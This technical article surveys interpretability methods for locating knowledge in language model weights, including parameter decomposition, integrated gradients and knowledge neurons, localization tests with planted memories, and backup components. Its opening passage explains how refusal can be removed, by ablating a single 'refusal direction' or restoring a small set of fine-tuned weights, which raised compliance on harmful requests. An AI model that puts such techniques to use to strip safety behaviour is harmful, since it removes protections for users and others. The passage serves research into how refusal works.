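To refuse selectively, a model has to recognize a harmful request, decide to decline and produce a suitable reply. The base model probably learned a good deal about harmful requests from its training text, and the 99% of weights that were not chosen keep whatever fine-tuning added to them. The chosen 1% might only connect that knowledge to the decision to decline, rather than store refusal itself. Restoring those weights would then work like disabling the late attention head that copies "Shanghai" forward.

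Another method that Arora and colleagues tested makes such a switch plausible. It finds a single direction in the residual stream that carries refusal and alters the weights so that no component can write to it. This raised the score on harmful requests to 68.6 with little effect on other abilities. If refusal passes through one direction, weights that write to or read from that direction could control refusal without storing what to refuse. The training objective would favour such weights, because it rewards stopping refusals with the smallest budget.

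A stronger test would be to move the same 1% of weights from the fine-tuned model into the base model. If the base model did not start refusing, other changes must also contribute. If it did, those weights would be enough to produce refusal, given what the base model had already learned, but they could still be just a switch. Researchers could also retrain the altered model on a handful of refusals. If it quickly began to refuse many other kinds of harmful request, it probably still had most of what refusal requires.

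### Splitting the weights into components

All these methods rank parts that someone has chosen in advance, such as heads or rows of a matrix. As the toy matrix shows, a fact can instead lie along a direction that runs through many weights. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, tried to find such directions from a network's weights and behaviour. Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), writes the weights as a sum of components, each of which can span the whole network. It trains the components to meet three requirements:

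- *Faithfulness:* the components add up to the network's original weights.
- *Minimality:* the network needs as few of them as possible for any one input.
- *Simplicity:* each uses few layers and few independent directions within each layer.

Minimality means we should split the toy matrix into the two training updates, because each person then needs only one component. If we split it by column, both people need both components, because (3, 1) is (2, 2) plus (1, −1). Braun and colleagues give the example of a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue. They argue that a single direction in weight space implements the fact, even if many neurons in several layers hold it. Removing that direction should change the output when the network uses the fact, and otherwise leave it unchanged.

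To decide which components an input needs, APD multiplies each component by the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. It keeps the k components with the largest results and trains them to reproduce the network's output without the rest. This calculation is exact for the toy matrix because the matrix is linear. Zhu's component contributes (3, 1) for Zhu and nothing for Ruiz.

The gradient estimate can be badly wrong in an attention head. Suppose a head splits its attention between Zhu's name and one other token, and a component raises the name's score by 10, so that the name gets 99.995% of the attention. Small changes in the score then barely affect attention, so the gradient estimate is that removing the component would lower attention on the name by about 0.05 percentage points. Attention would actually fall to 50%, a drop roughly a thousand times as large. Braun and colleagues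 name this saturation as a likely reason their method was unreliable. The method recovered the known components of three toy networks, but it needed careful tuning, and each component took up as much memory as the whole network.

### From gradients to random ablation

In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) stopped using gradients to choose the active components. They objected that gradient attributions often approximate causal importance poorly and sometimes fail basic sanity checks. Their method, SPD, instead defines a component's importance for an input by how much ablating the component changes the output.

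SPD splits each weight matrix into *subcomponents*, each the outer product of two vectors, which takes much less memory. A small auxiliary network predicts an importance g between 0 and 1 for every subcomponent on every input. The method then multiplies each subcomponent by a random number between g and 1, and trains the subcomponents and the predictions so that the output stays the same. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 stays intact, while one with an importance of 0 may be partly or completely removed. A penalty on g pushes the predictions down, so a subcomponent gets a high importance only if shrinking it would change the output.

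Requiring the output to be preserved under *every* combination of these ablations is stricter than removing all the unimportant subcomponents together. If two subcomponents cancel each other out, removing both changes nothing, but removing either one alone changes the output, so both must count as important. SPD recovered the known mechanisms in all the toy networks on which Braun and colleagues had tested APD, and in two harder ones.

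The requirement treats redundancy differently. Suppose two MLPs both store Zhu's birthplace, and either is enough to produce "Shanghai". If the method marks the first as important, the second can vary freely without changing the answer, and the penalty discourages marking both. The second MLP then counts as unimportant on sentences about Zhu, even though it stores his birthplace. Low importance therefore shows only that the model can do without a component on that input as long as the important ones remain.

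### Adversarial ablation in a language model

Random ablation can easily miss the rare combination of ablations that breaks the output. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (April 2026), Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues added a search for the most damaging combination that the importance values allow. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), keeps the three requirements of APD and adds a fourth, *mechanistic faithfulness*, which requires that any set of components that includes the important ones be enough to reproduce the output.

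The fourth requirement rules out a decomposition that is only a lookup table. For each training text, someone could invent a component that alone produces the network's output on that text, then add one more component to make the total match the original weights. Each text would then need only one component, but the components would have nothing to do with how the network works. VPD would reject this decomposition because partly restoring the components made for other texts would usually spoil the output.

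Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a language model with four layers and 67 million weights. They allowed 38,912 subcomponents, of which the decomposition used about 10,000. On average, 205 were important at any one token. Allowing more subcomponents hardly changed how many were used, which suggests that the method was not producing ever narrower ones just because more were allowed.

The decomposition is only an approximation. The original model had a loss of 2.71, compared with 2.72 with all the subcomponents in place and 2.84 with random ablations. Keeping only the important subcomponents gave a loss between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the threshold, which the original model had reached within about the first tenth of its training. The adversarial search could also still break the model. The divergence between its outputs and the original's was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching and 25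 after 160, where 0 means no difference. Bushnaq and colleagues do not think complete robustness is desirable, because an adversary can add up tiny effects from thousands of irrelevant subcomponents, but they want more robustness than this.

An example from Bushnaq and colleagues shows how a small explanation can look complete when it isn't. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. A search without the adversary found six subcomponents that alone gave "her" a probability of 0.895. They form two short paths, one carrying information about gender from "princess" and the other responding to "lost". But when an adversary could restore any mixture of the other subcomponents, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. A search that included the adversary kept 150 subcomponents, which gave "her" a probability of 0.443 under the same kind of attack.

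The six subcomponents are enough to produce "her", but they omit whatever suppresses the competing predictions. They give "her" a higher probability than the full model does, much like the benchmark score of 5.6 for Matryoshka Attribution. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that many published circuits have the same fault, because researchers found them using masks they had not tested adversarially.

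### Changing a component by hand

Each subcomponent is an outer product, so it has a read direction and a write direction. Bushnaq and colleagues found six subcomponents, all in the second MLP matrix of one layer, that respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but not to the same character elsewhere. They kept the read direction of one of these and replaced its write direction with one that favours the letter "o". The model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

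For comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues trained LoRA adapters on the same matrix to produce the same effect while changing as little else as possible. An adapter trained on 10 examples disturbed the surrounding text less than the manual edit did, but disturbed general text more. An adapter trained on 947 examples did better on both measures. The researchers describe the manual edit as a proof of concept and admit that they chose a favourable case.

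The edit is good evidence that this subcomponent responds to emoticons, because an unselective one would have put the letter "o" in many other places. It is weaker evidence that the subcomponent stored which character usually follows the colon, because the edit replaced the old write direction. A strong enough new signal could also override the other five subcomponents, whatever they contained. ROME can likewise write a new birthplace into a layer that never stored the old one.

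### What importance says about meaning

VPD uses ablation to determine which subcomponents matter, but it still uses gradients to train the decomposition, to search for damaging ablations, and to estimate how strongly one subcomponent affects another. Bushnaq and colleagues use these estimates to draw the paths between subcomponents, as in the princess example. For each pair, they multiply the earlier subcomponent's activation by its importance and by the rate at which the later subcomponent's activation changes with the earlier one's. They warn that a saturated attention head can make this measure too small, the same problem that led to the change from APD to SPD.

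Even a perfect measure of importance would not show where a concept is stored. In the model's second layer, two subcomponents that together make attention heads attend to recent tokens are important on 96.7% and 99.8% of all tokens, but they store nothing specific to any person or place. Another subcomponent, in the last attention layer, seems mainly to set the typical size of the activations. Removing it ruined the model's ability to close a bracket, though it probably has no particular role in that task.

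A subcomponent that is important only in certain contexts is a better candidate for storing a concept, but the researcher still has to work out what those contexts have in common. Bushnaq and colleagues had a language model label the subcomponents from text examples where they were active, and found that some labels missed an obvious pattern. One subcomponent on the path from "princess" responds to female names and other words associated with women, but also to scientific text. Removing a later subcomponent on the same path changes the model's top prediction from "her" to "his", so the model uses it to choose the pronoun. However, that subcomponent might only carry forward gender information from an earlier layer. Braun and colleagues had cautioned that such components are better understood as steps in a network's algorithm than as representations of properties of the input.

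A decomposition might eventually help explain weight changes as well. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest expressing the gradient from a training step as a combination of known subcomponents, to show which ones the step strengthens, weakens or alters. In the toy matrix, another step on a sentence about Zhu would then appear as a change to Zhu's component rather than to all four weights. They also suggest decomposing the whole difference between a model and its fine-tuned version. Either approach would describe the changes made by training in terms of parts the model uses, but the description would be only as reliable as the labels on those parts.

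## Integrated gradients and the claim of knowledge neurons

A saturated attention head has a near-zero gradient even when the network depends on it. To avoid this problem, Bushnaq and colleagues ablated components instead of using gradients. *Integrated gradients*, an older remedy, keeps the gradients but takes them at many points. It led to the claim that a language model stores each fact in a few "knowledge neurons".

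### From one slope to many

An attribution score gives a component a share of the responsibility for an output. Let F be the output, such as the probability of "Shanghai", and let x_i be one of the numbers F depends on, which may be an input to the network or the activation of a neuron inside it. The simplest score is *gradient times input*:

x_i × ∂F/∂x_i

If F is a weighted sum, this is exactly what x_i adds to it. Otherwise it is a straight-line estimate of how much F would fall if x_i were zero.

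Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show how the estimate can fail, using a network with a single ReLU:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The output equals x until x reaches 1, then stays at 1. At x = 0.5 the slope is 1, so the score is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, which is correct. At x = 2 the slope is 0, so the score is 2 × 0 = 0, although setting x to zero would lower the output from 1 to 0.

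Integrated gradients uses the average slope along a straight line to x from a *baseline* x′, which stands for the absence of any signal:

score of x_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the average slope is ½ and the score is 2 × ½ = 1. Researchers approximate the integral by averaging the gradients at evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough.

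The scores of all the inputs add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called *completeness*. If there is only one input, its score is simply the difference between the two outputs, so the answer depends heavily on the baseline:

| Baseline | Output at baseline | Average slope on the way to 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | ½ | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | ⅓ | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

For an image, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image as the baseline. The right choice for a neuron is less clear. Suppose a neuron has activation 3.0 on a sentence about Zhu and 2.9 on average text. The score covers the effect of the full 3.0 if the baseline is zero, though nearly all of that activation has nothing to do with Zhu, and only the effect of the 0.1 above average if the baseline is the average.

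Sundararajan and colleagues justified integrated gradients with axioms, such as the rule that interchangeable inputs with equal values must get equal scores. Other researchers found counterexamples to the claim that only this method satisfies the axioms. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives four other sets of axioms that, within a class of methods, only integrated gradients satisfies. But these axioms are about how to divide up a change in the output, not where a network stores information.

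### Picking out knowledge neurons

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) applied integrated gradients to the neurons of BERT, an early language model that fills in blanks using the words on both sides. They used a version with 12 layers of 3,072 MLP neurons each, and treated each MLP as a memory. The MLP's first matrix determines how active each neuron is. Its second matrix holds a vector for each neuron, the *value slot*, which the MLP adds to the residual stream in proportion to the neuron's activity.

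For the fact that Dublin is the capital of Ireland, the model sees "The capital of Ireland is" followed by a blank. If a neuron's normal activation at the blank is w, its score is

w × ∫₀¹ P′(αw) dα

where P(αw) is the probability of "Dublin" when the researchers set that neuron's activation to αw, and P′ is the slope of P. Dai and colleagues approximated the integral with 20 points, then chose neurons in three steps:

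1. They wrote several different prompts for the same fact, about nine on average.
2. For each prompt, they kept the neurons that scored more than 20% of the highest score.
3. They kept only neurons that passed this test on most of the prompts, to filter out those that respond to particular wording.

The threshold for "most" started at 70% and was then adjusted for each kind of fact until the average number of neurons was between 2 and 5. "Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" reports an average of 4.13 knowledge neurons per fact, but this tuning would have produced a small number wherever BERT stored its facts.

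As written, the formula changes only one neuron. By completeness, the exact score is therefore P(w) − P(0), which is how much the answer's probability falls when that neuron is set to zero. Integrated gradients thus estimates the effect of an ablation and has the same weaknesses as ablation. Suppose two neurons each have an activation of 1, and the answer's probability depends on their sum but stops rising when the sum reaches 1. Either neuron is enough, so removing one doesn't change the probability, and both score zero. Moving both neurons along the path together would split the credit equally between them. The score also can't distinguish neurons that store a fact from neurons that read it out, because ablating either kind can stop recall.

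Dai and colleagues also scored neurons only at the blank, where BERT predicts the answer. In the small transformers that Zucchet and colleagues trained, the MLPs that store a birthplace act earlier, at the name. A search at the point of prediction would miss those MLPs and find components that help output the answer. BERT reads in both directions and may work differently, but most of the neurons the search found were in its top layers, where they seem at least as likely to read out the answer as to store it.

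### What suppression and amplification showed

Dai and colleagues tested the chosen neurons on 27,738 facts of 34 kinds. Setting a fact's knowledge neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. For comparison, they chose about as many neurons by activation alone. Setting those to zero lowered the probability by 1.5%, and doubling their activations lowered it by 1.3%.

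The suppression result mostly confirms that the scoring worked, since the score already estimates the effect of setting a neuron to zero. The doubling result is more independent because it takes the neurons beyond the range that the score covers. Both results show that the neurons influence the answer. Neither test included random neurons as a control, which Huang and colleagues later added in GPT-J, with mixed results.

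The overlap between facts is better evidence that the neurons are specific to something. Two facts of the same kind, such as two birthplaces, shared an average of 1.23 neurons, while two facts of different kinds shared 0.09. The neurons Dai and colleagues chose by activation were much less specific, with overlaps of 2.85 and 1.92.

"Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" also measures the neurons' activation on sentences from the web. The average was 0.485 on sentences that mentioned both halves of a fact, with the answer blanked out, and 0.019 on sentences that mentioned only the subject, with a random word blanked out. For the fact that the footballer Cao Yunding comes from Shanghai, the neurons responded most to sentences about Cao's birth and least to sentences that mentioned Cao's club, Shanghai Shenhua. So the neurons respond to more than the presence of a name and a city. But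 a neuron that activates whenever the missing word is a birthplace would also produce this result, without storing where any particular person was born.

An experiment on erasing facts raises the same doubt. Dai and colleagues took the 20 neurons that appeared most often across all birthplace facts and set their value slots to zero. BERT's perplexity on birthplaces, which is the exponential of its average loss, rose from 1,450 to 2,996, while its perplexity on other kinds of fact rose by only about 1%. These neurons matter to birthplaces in particular, but the researchers chose them because many people's birthplace facts shared them, and a general readout for birthplaces would be shared in the same way. BERT also predicted these birthplaces poorly before the erasure, since a perplexity of 1,450 corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 1 in 1,450.

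To change a fact instead of erasing it, "Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" subtracted the old answer's embedding from the value slots of about four neurons and added eight times the new answer's embedding. The new answer became the model's top prediction in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when random neurons were edited. The edit needs neurons that are active on the prompt and connected to the output, and random neurons are often inactive. The edit can therefore succeed even if the chosen neurons did not store the old fact, just as a ROME edit can succeed in an empty layer.

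Dai and colleagues called these studies preliminary and usually wrote that the neurons "express" a fact. The stronger claim, that models store facts in the MLP neurons that such searches find, became known as the knowledge neuron thesis.

### The same method applied to grammar

In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran the same search on rules of grammar. They used 1,000 pairs of sentences in which only one has the right word before a noun, such as "Carl cures those horses" and "Carl cures that horses".

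The search found one neuron for plural words and another for singular ones. It identified the plural neuron for every combination of "these" or "those" with a noun, and the singular neuron for 93% of the combinations with "this" and 75% with "that". It identified neither neuron for words of the opposite number. By several measures, the grammar was about as concentrated in a few neurons as the facts were, and both sets of neurons were in BERT's top layers.

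Suppressing the plural neuron also made other plural words less likely, including "both" and "several", which were not used to find the neuron. But it had the same effect on "scattered", which often comes before plural nouns and can also come before singular ones, as in "scattered rioting". Niu and colleagues conclude that the neuron tracks which words tend to occur together rather than the grammatical rule.

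They also found that suppressing the neurons seldom changed which word the model preferred. On the same sentences, BERT preferred the correct word 100% of the time before the intervention and 94.8% afterwards, the largest fall on any of the agreement tests they compared. For facts, they cite an evaluation in which edits to knowledge neurons succeeded between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and the dataset. These results are compatible with the 29% drop that Dai and colleagues found. An answer with a probability of 60% would still have about 43% after a 29% fall, which may be more than any other word gets.

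Niu and colleagues' last objection is about what it means to know something. A person who knew a new fact would carry it over to equivalent sentences, but GPT-2 XL did not do this after they edited it with ROME. When they edited the model to say that the capital of Canada is Rome, it still continued "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still recommended a dentist for tooth pain. They therefore argue that MLPs store "token expression patterns" and not knowledge.

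The grammar results show that the search finds influential neurons for whatever prediction a researcher chooses, so it doesn't specifically detect facts. The neurons could still store information. A neuron's weights could hold the information that "those" goes with plural nouns, which would count as storage in the narrower sense. Redundancy could also explain why few predictions changed. The model might store the capital of Canada once for each direction of the question, so an edit to one copy would leave the other intact. Niu and colleagues make a good case against knowledge in their demanding sense, but their tests don't settle whether the chosen neurons hold information specific to a fact.

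### Neurons that recur whatever the fact

Balogh challenged the claim more directly in April 2026 by asking what else the chosen neurons do. The last MLP layer of GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons, and Balogh describes 27 of them as a routing group. Seven of these fire on most ordinary text. The other 20 push the output towards common words such as "the" and "and", suppress unsuitable candidates, or mark the boundaries of paragraphs and clauses.

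Balogh applied the method of Dai and colleagues to this layer with 20 factual prompts and took the 20 highest-scoring neurons for each. On average, 7.3 of the 20 belonged to the routing group, whereas random selection would give about 0.18 (20 × 27 / 3,072). Eight of the routing neurons each appeared for 16 to 19 of the 20 prompts, although the answers included cities, a planet and the symbol for gold. A neuron that stored one of these facts should not appear for nearly all the others.

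Removing the top 20 neurons raised the probability of the right answer by 8.0 percentage points on average. The probability rose on 17 of the 20 prompts, hardly changed on 2 and fell on 1. According to Balogh, these neurons favour common function words, so removing them lets through the factual answer that attention has already placed in the residual stream. For the prompt "In 1969, astronauts landed on the", for example, "moon" was the top prediction before the MLP acted. Five of the routing neurons shifted the prediction towards "the", and the rest of the layer brought it back to "moon".

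The baseline of zero may explain why the same neurons kept appearing. Three of the eight are active on between 79% and 88% of all tokens. With that baseline, a neuron like this can score high on every prompt just because it is usually active. Requiring high scores on several wordings of one fact would not remove it, because it scores well on any wording, but comparing its scores across different facts would.

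The rise of 8.0 points is harder to explain. Under the formula of Dai and colleagues, removing a single neuron with a high positive score must lower the answer's probability. The 20 neurons may interact when removed together. Alternatively, Balogh may have ranked neurons by absolute score or moved the whole layer along the path at once, but the paper doesn't specify which.

In a separate test that did not use integrated gradients, Balogh took 160 factual prompts and added up what the roughly 3,040 neurons outside the routing group contributed to each possible next word. The correct word ranked in the top ten on only 18 prompts, mostly ones where the context left little choice, such as "300,000 km per" followed by "second". For the prompt about the capital of France, "Paris" ranked 6,092nd.

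This evidence covers a very small part of the question. It comes from one author, who studied one layer of one model with 124 million weights and used only 20 prompts in the attribution test. A last layer can do little except adjust a prediction made by earlier layers, and Balogh accepts that MLPs in the middle of the model promote the right answers. Balogh also acknowledges that the comparison with chance exaggerates the overlap, because routing neurons are influential by definition and the method selects influential neurons.

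Balogh did not test BERT and leaves open whether BERT's knowledge neurons store facts. Some evidence suggests that BERT differs. If its knowledge neurons were general routing neurons, facts of different kinds should have shared many of them, but Dai and colleagues found an overlap of only 0.09. Their stricter selection of neurons may account for part of this difference.

### Planting information at a known location

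None of these studies could check a score against the true location of a fact. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, made this possible by planting information themselves. They used 156 sentences defining things, such as a variant of the COVID-19 virus, that became widely known in 2021, too late for any of the models to have learned about them. For each sentence, they randomly chose 1% of the value slots across all MLP layers of a model and trained only those until the model had memorized the sentence. They then took the 1% of neurons in each layer that each method scored highest and measured *recall*, the share of the trained neurons that the method found.

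They compared five methods:

- *Activation* multiplies each neuron's activation by the length of its value slot, without using gradients.
- *Zeroing one at a time* measures how much the loss rises when each neuron is removed.
- *Integrated gradients* takes the path from zero to the neurons' normal activations.
- *Slimming* and *Hard Concrete* both train a mask over the neurons that keeps as few as possible while the model still recites the sentence. Hard Concrete also pushes each mask value close to 0 or 1.

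The masks resemble the one in Matryoshka Attribution. Gradient descent sets the mask values, so these methods use gradients too, but they select neurons jointly. The table gives recall in percent:

| Method | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 XL | Pythia 2.8B | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 49.5 | 29.7 | 34.3 | 36.8 |
| Slimming | 48.1 | 19.3 | 37.0 | 39.9 |
| Zeroing one at a time | 24.9 | 4.1 | 10.6 | not run |
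| Integrated gradients | 20.5 | 4.3 | 11.6 | 12.8 |
| Activation | 3.0 | 2.1 | 7.8 | 7.9 |
| Random | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Every method beat chance, so attribution scores contain information about where a model has stored something. Integrated gradients found between 4 and 20 times as many planted neurons as random choice, and the masks found between 19 and 50 times as many. When the researchers planted each sentence in only 0.1% of the value slots and asked for 0.1% of the neurons, Hard Concrete found about half of the planted neurons in every model, and integrated gradients found between 14% and 54%. In both Pythia models, the simple activation score did slightly better than integrated gradients.

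Each method chose as many neurons as there were planted ones, so a recall of 12.8% means that about 87% of the chosen neurons were wrong. The value slots of these wrongly chosen neurons had not changed, so they could not contain what training had just added. The neurons scored highly because the model used them to produce the sentence, which is the confusion of influence with storage that Balogh describes.

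Chang and colleagues point out that their ground truth is imperfect, since some planted neurons may have contributed little to memorizing the sentence. Some of the missed neurons may therefore have stored nothing useful, which could explain why recall was higher when they planted the sentence in fewer neurons. A random 1% of the neurons is also an artificial place to put a sentence, and ordinary training may make information easier or harder to find.

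Zeroing one neuron at a time did about as well as integrated gradients, which fits how closely the two methods are related. Chang and colleagues think the masks did better because they test many neurons together, whereas the other methods score each neuron alone.

### Erasing text that a model already knows

The second test of Chang and colleagues used passages that the models had memorized in ordinary training, including poems, addresses and software licences. The true location is unknown here, so they removed the chosen neurons and checked whether the model forgot the target passage and still remembered the others. In Pythia 6.9B, they removed 0.5% of the neurons in every layer except the lowest:

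| Method | Fall in accuracy on the target passage | Fall on other memorized passages |
|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 57.7 points | 14.7 points |
| Slimming | 48.7 points | 11.3 points |
| Integrated gradients | 32.3 points | 4.9 points |
| Activation | 26.8 points | 8.1 points |
| Random | 0.2 points | 0.2 points |

Integrated gradients erased less of the target than the masks did, but in this model it did the least damage elsewhere relative to its effect on the target. None of the methods isolated a single passage. In GPT-2 XL, removing the neurons chosen for one mailing address also harmed the model's memory of other addresses, and removing those chosen for one famous line from a poem, Shakespeare or the Bible harmed its memory of other such lines. Chang and colleagues suggest that the methods may be imprecise, or that models may use the same neurons to memorize related texts. If they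 do, even a perfect method could not find neurons that store only one passage.

The two tests ranked the methods in nearly the same order, which is some evidence that each measures something real. Both tests concern passages that a model reproduces word for word, which Chang and colleagues distinguish from knowledge of a fact that a person can ask about in many ways. The results support the claim that researchers can partly localize a memorized text, but they are weaker evidence that the same methods can localize a fact such as Zhu's birthplace.

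Later work on removing memorized text has used these methods for comparison. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) reuses Hard Concrete and integrated gradients to choose which neurons to remove. *Mitigating Memorization in Language Models* finds that most earlier ways to remove such text, including those of Chang and colleagues, trade speed against effectiveness. It proposes Balanced Subnet, which outperformed them on several measures.

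### Are neurons the right unit?

If related passages share neurons, single neurons may be the wrong unit to study. *The Knowledge Microscope* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2025) compared knowledge neurons with sparse autoencoder features in two Gemma-2 models. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to express a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a much larger set.

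Removing the features found in the residual stream after the MLPs lowered the probability of the right answer by about 85%, nearly twice as much as removing the chosen neurons. Removing a single feature could lower it by about 60%, roughly three times as much as removing a single neuron. The features were also mostly inactive on unrelated facts, while the neurons were often active.

These results are good evidence that a single neuron is a poor unit for separating one fact from another, but they don't show that the features store facts. The residual stream carries everything earlier layers have written to it, so removing a feature for "Shanghai" from the stream would block the answer no matter where the model had stored the fact.

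### Neurons compared with training examples

*Instance attribution* explains a prediction by scoring how much each training example influenced it, whereas *neuron attribution* scores the neurons. If both methods found the source of a piece of knowledge, the influential examples and the important neurons should reflect the same knowledge.

*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, a keynote at the European Conference on Information Retrieval (Augenstein, 2025), describes a study that compared methods for finding influential examples with methods for finding important neurons, on tasks such as fact checking and question answering. The researchers identified the neurons that matched the most influential examples and the examples that matched the most important neurons. They then tested whether the selected neurons were enough to produce a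 prediction, and whether suppressing those neurons changed it.

The two kinds of attribution gave different explanations of the same predictions. The researchers could also remove most MLP neurons without changing the predictions much, which Augenstein takes as evidence against the assumption that these neurons hold most of the model's knowledge. Attention weights may encode more of it than earlier work assumed, but redundancy would also explain the result. Some tasks also had only a few possible answers, and a model can often get these right with much of its knowledge missing. To save computing time, the study looked only at the MLP classification layers.

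We should expect the two methods to disagree somewhat, because an example can shape the weights early in training without leaving a trace in the neurons that matter most to a later prediction. Fine-tuning a model on the influential examples worked no better than fine-tuning it on the same number of random ones, apparently because the influential examples were too similar to each other. Combining the two methods did help with the narrower task of finding cases where a model had learned to rely on particular words in its training data rather than the meaning of the sentences.

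## Gradient size compared with the effect of removing a part

Scoring the parts of a network by their gradients takes less compute than ablation, because one backward pass scores every part. The scores are a useful substitute for ablation only if the parts with large scores are the ones whose removal matters, and this can be false even in a network with just two parts.

### Two parts that do the same job

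Suppose two parts, a and b, each add 1 to a total, and the network gives the right answer if the total exceeds 0.5. The loss is −log σ(a + b − 0.5), where σ(a + b − 0.5) is the probability of the right answer. With both parts in place, that probability is 0.82, and the gradient for each part is −(1 − 0.82), or about −0.18.

Now suppose a second network has the same parts, but its output is min(1, a + b), which stops rising when the total reaches 1. The table shows what removal does in each network:

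| Parts removed | Total | First network: loss | First network: answer | Second network: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0.20 | right | 1 |
| One | 1 | 0.47 | right | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 0.97 | wrong | 0 |

In the first network, both parts have clear gradients. Removing either one leaves the answer right, but removing both makes it wrong. Someone who removed them one at a time and checked only the answers might wrongly conclude that both parts are useless despite their gradients.

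In the second network, both gradients are zero because the total is already well past 1. Removing either part alone changes nothing, but removing both takes the output from 1 to 0. Suppose we add a third part, c, which is also active but has an outgoing weight of zero. Its gradient is zero too, and removing it changes nothing, so neither measurement distinguishes c from a and b. If we remove a first, however, removing b takes the output to 0, while removing c still has no effect.

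*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a dormant backup and an irrelevant part can have the same activation, gradient and effect of being removed alone, so any score that depends only on these three can fail to tell them apart.

### Backups in a language model

Gong and colleagues studied such backups in GPT-2 Small, using sentences like "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Three attention heads do much of the copying of the right name to the output. The model's score for the right name is 2.57 higher than for the wrong one, and removing all three heads changes this margin by only 0.28. Eight other heads, which earlier researchers had identified as backups, take over. Removing the main heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

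To find the backups, Gong and colleagues measured the effect of removing each head, both with the three main heads in place and without them. They then ranked the heads by how much the effect grew when the main heads were missing. This ranking placed a backup above a head that is not a backup 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best gradient-based score on the intact model and 50% for a random ranking.

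But a gradient-based score worked almost as well as their method when they compared its values before and after removing the main heads, so its earlier failure came mostly from measuring only the intact model. When they removed other sets of three heads and caused similar damage, their method no longer found the backups, so it was not just responding to general disruption. The method requires knowing the main heads in advance.

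*The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes similar compensation during factual recall. Ablating one attention layer caused another to make up for it, even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts during training and so might encourage backups. In the sentence about Mary and John, the backups copy a name already in the text, so they are spare readouts rather than copies of a stored fact.

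### When a gradient predicts the effect of a change

*Attribution patching* estimates the result of activation patching by multiplying the planned change in an activation by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared these estimates with the true effects of patching the connections between components. The estimates were typically about twice as large as the true effects, and accounted for only 27% of the variation in those effects. In one extreme case, the effect levelled off as the change in activation grew, so the gradient at the start gave too high an estimate.

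Saturation can cause the opposite error, as in the second toy network. *AtP* (2024) found many components that had large effects but low gradient-based ranks, especially among the queries and keys that determine attention. Much of the error came from saturated attention heads, which Braun and colleagues also suspected of making APD unreliable. The paper proposes calculating the actual change in attention, then using a gradient only for the effect of that change on the rest of the model. With this correction, the method missed far fewer important queries and keys.

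In other settings, gradients predict the effects of removal very well. Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues (2019), in *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning*, wanted to make image classifiers smaller by removing filters, which are groups of weights that each respond to a particular pattern. They multiplied each weight by its gradient, squared the result and added up these squares for each filter. For networks trained on a large image collection, the scores had a rank correlation of more than 0.93 with the measured effects of removing single filters. (A rank correlation is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated.)

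They used these scores to remove 30% of the weights from one network, which lost only 0.02 percentage points of accuracy. They removed the weights gradually, training the network further and recomputing the scores between removals, because a filter's importance changes as others are removed. An alternative score, which added the products before squaring them, agreed poorly with the true effects for large groups of weights, because average gradients approach zero by the end of training.

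### Large gradients on parts that seem unimportant

Ye (2026), in *The Gradient-Causal Gap*, found much weaker agreement in small transformers that learned to reverse or sort lists of numbers. Each network had 20 components (16 attention heads and 4 MLPs). Ye trained them on lists of three to seven numbers and tested them on longer ones, choosing lengths at which they succeeded only some of the time.

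Ye measured the gradient size of one weight matrix in each component, the value matrix in a head or the second matrix in an MLP. The revised version of May 2026 divides the gradient size by the square root of the number of weights, so that matrices don't score higher just for being large. Ye then replaced each component's output with its average or zero and measured the fall in accuracy. In the revised version, the rank correlation between gradient size and the fall in accuracy was 0.72 for reversal but only 0.27 for sorting.

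In the revised version of the paper, removing the top two high-gradient parts from the sorting networks lowered accuracy by 25.4 percentage points, compared with 13.9 for the low-gradient parts. The first version included an example that suggested the high-gradient parts did nothing useful, since removing two of them raised accuracy by 3.5 points while removing two low-gradient parts lowered it by 32. That example came from the only one of the ten sorting runs in which the correlation was negative.

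The high-gradient parts looked unimportant because Ye had first removed them one at a time. Each removal caused an average drop of 3.1 points, but removing them together caused a drop of 43.8. These parts were redundant rather than idle, like a and b in the first toy network.

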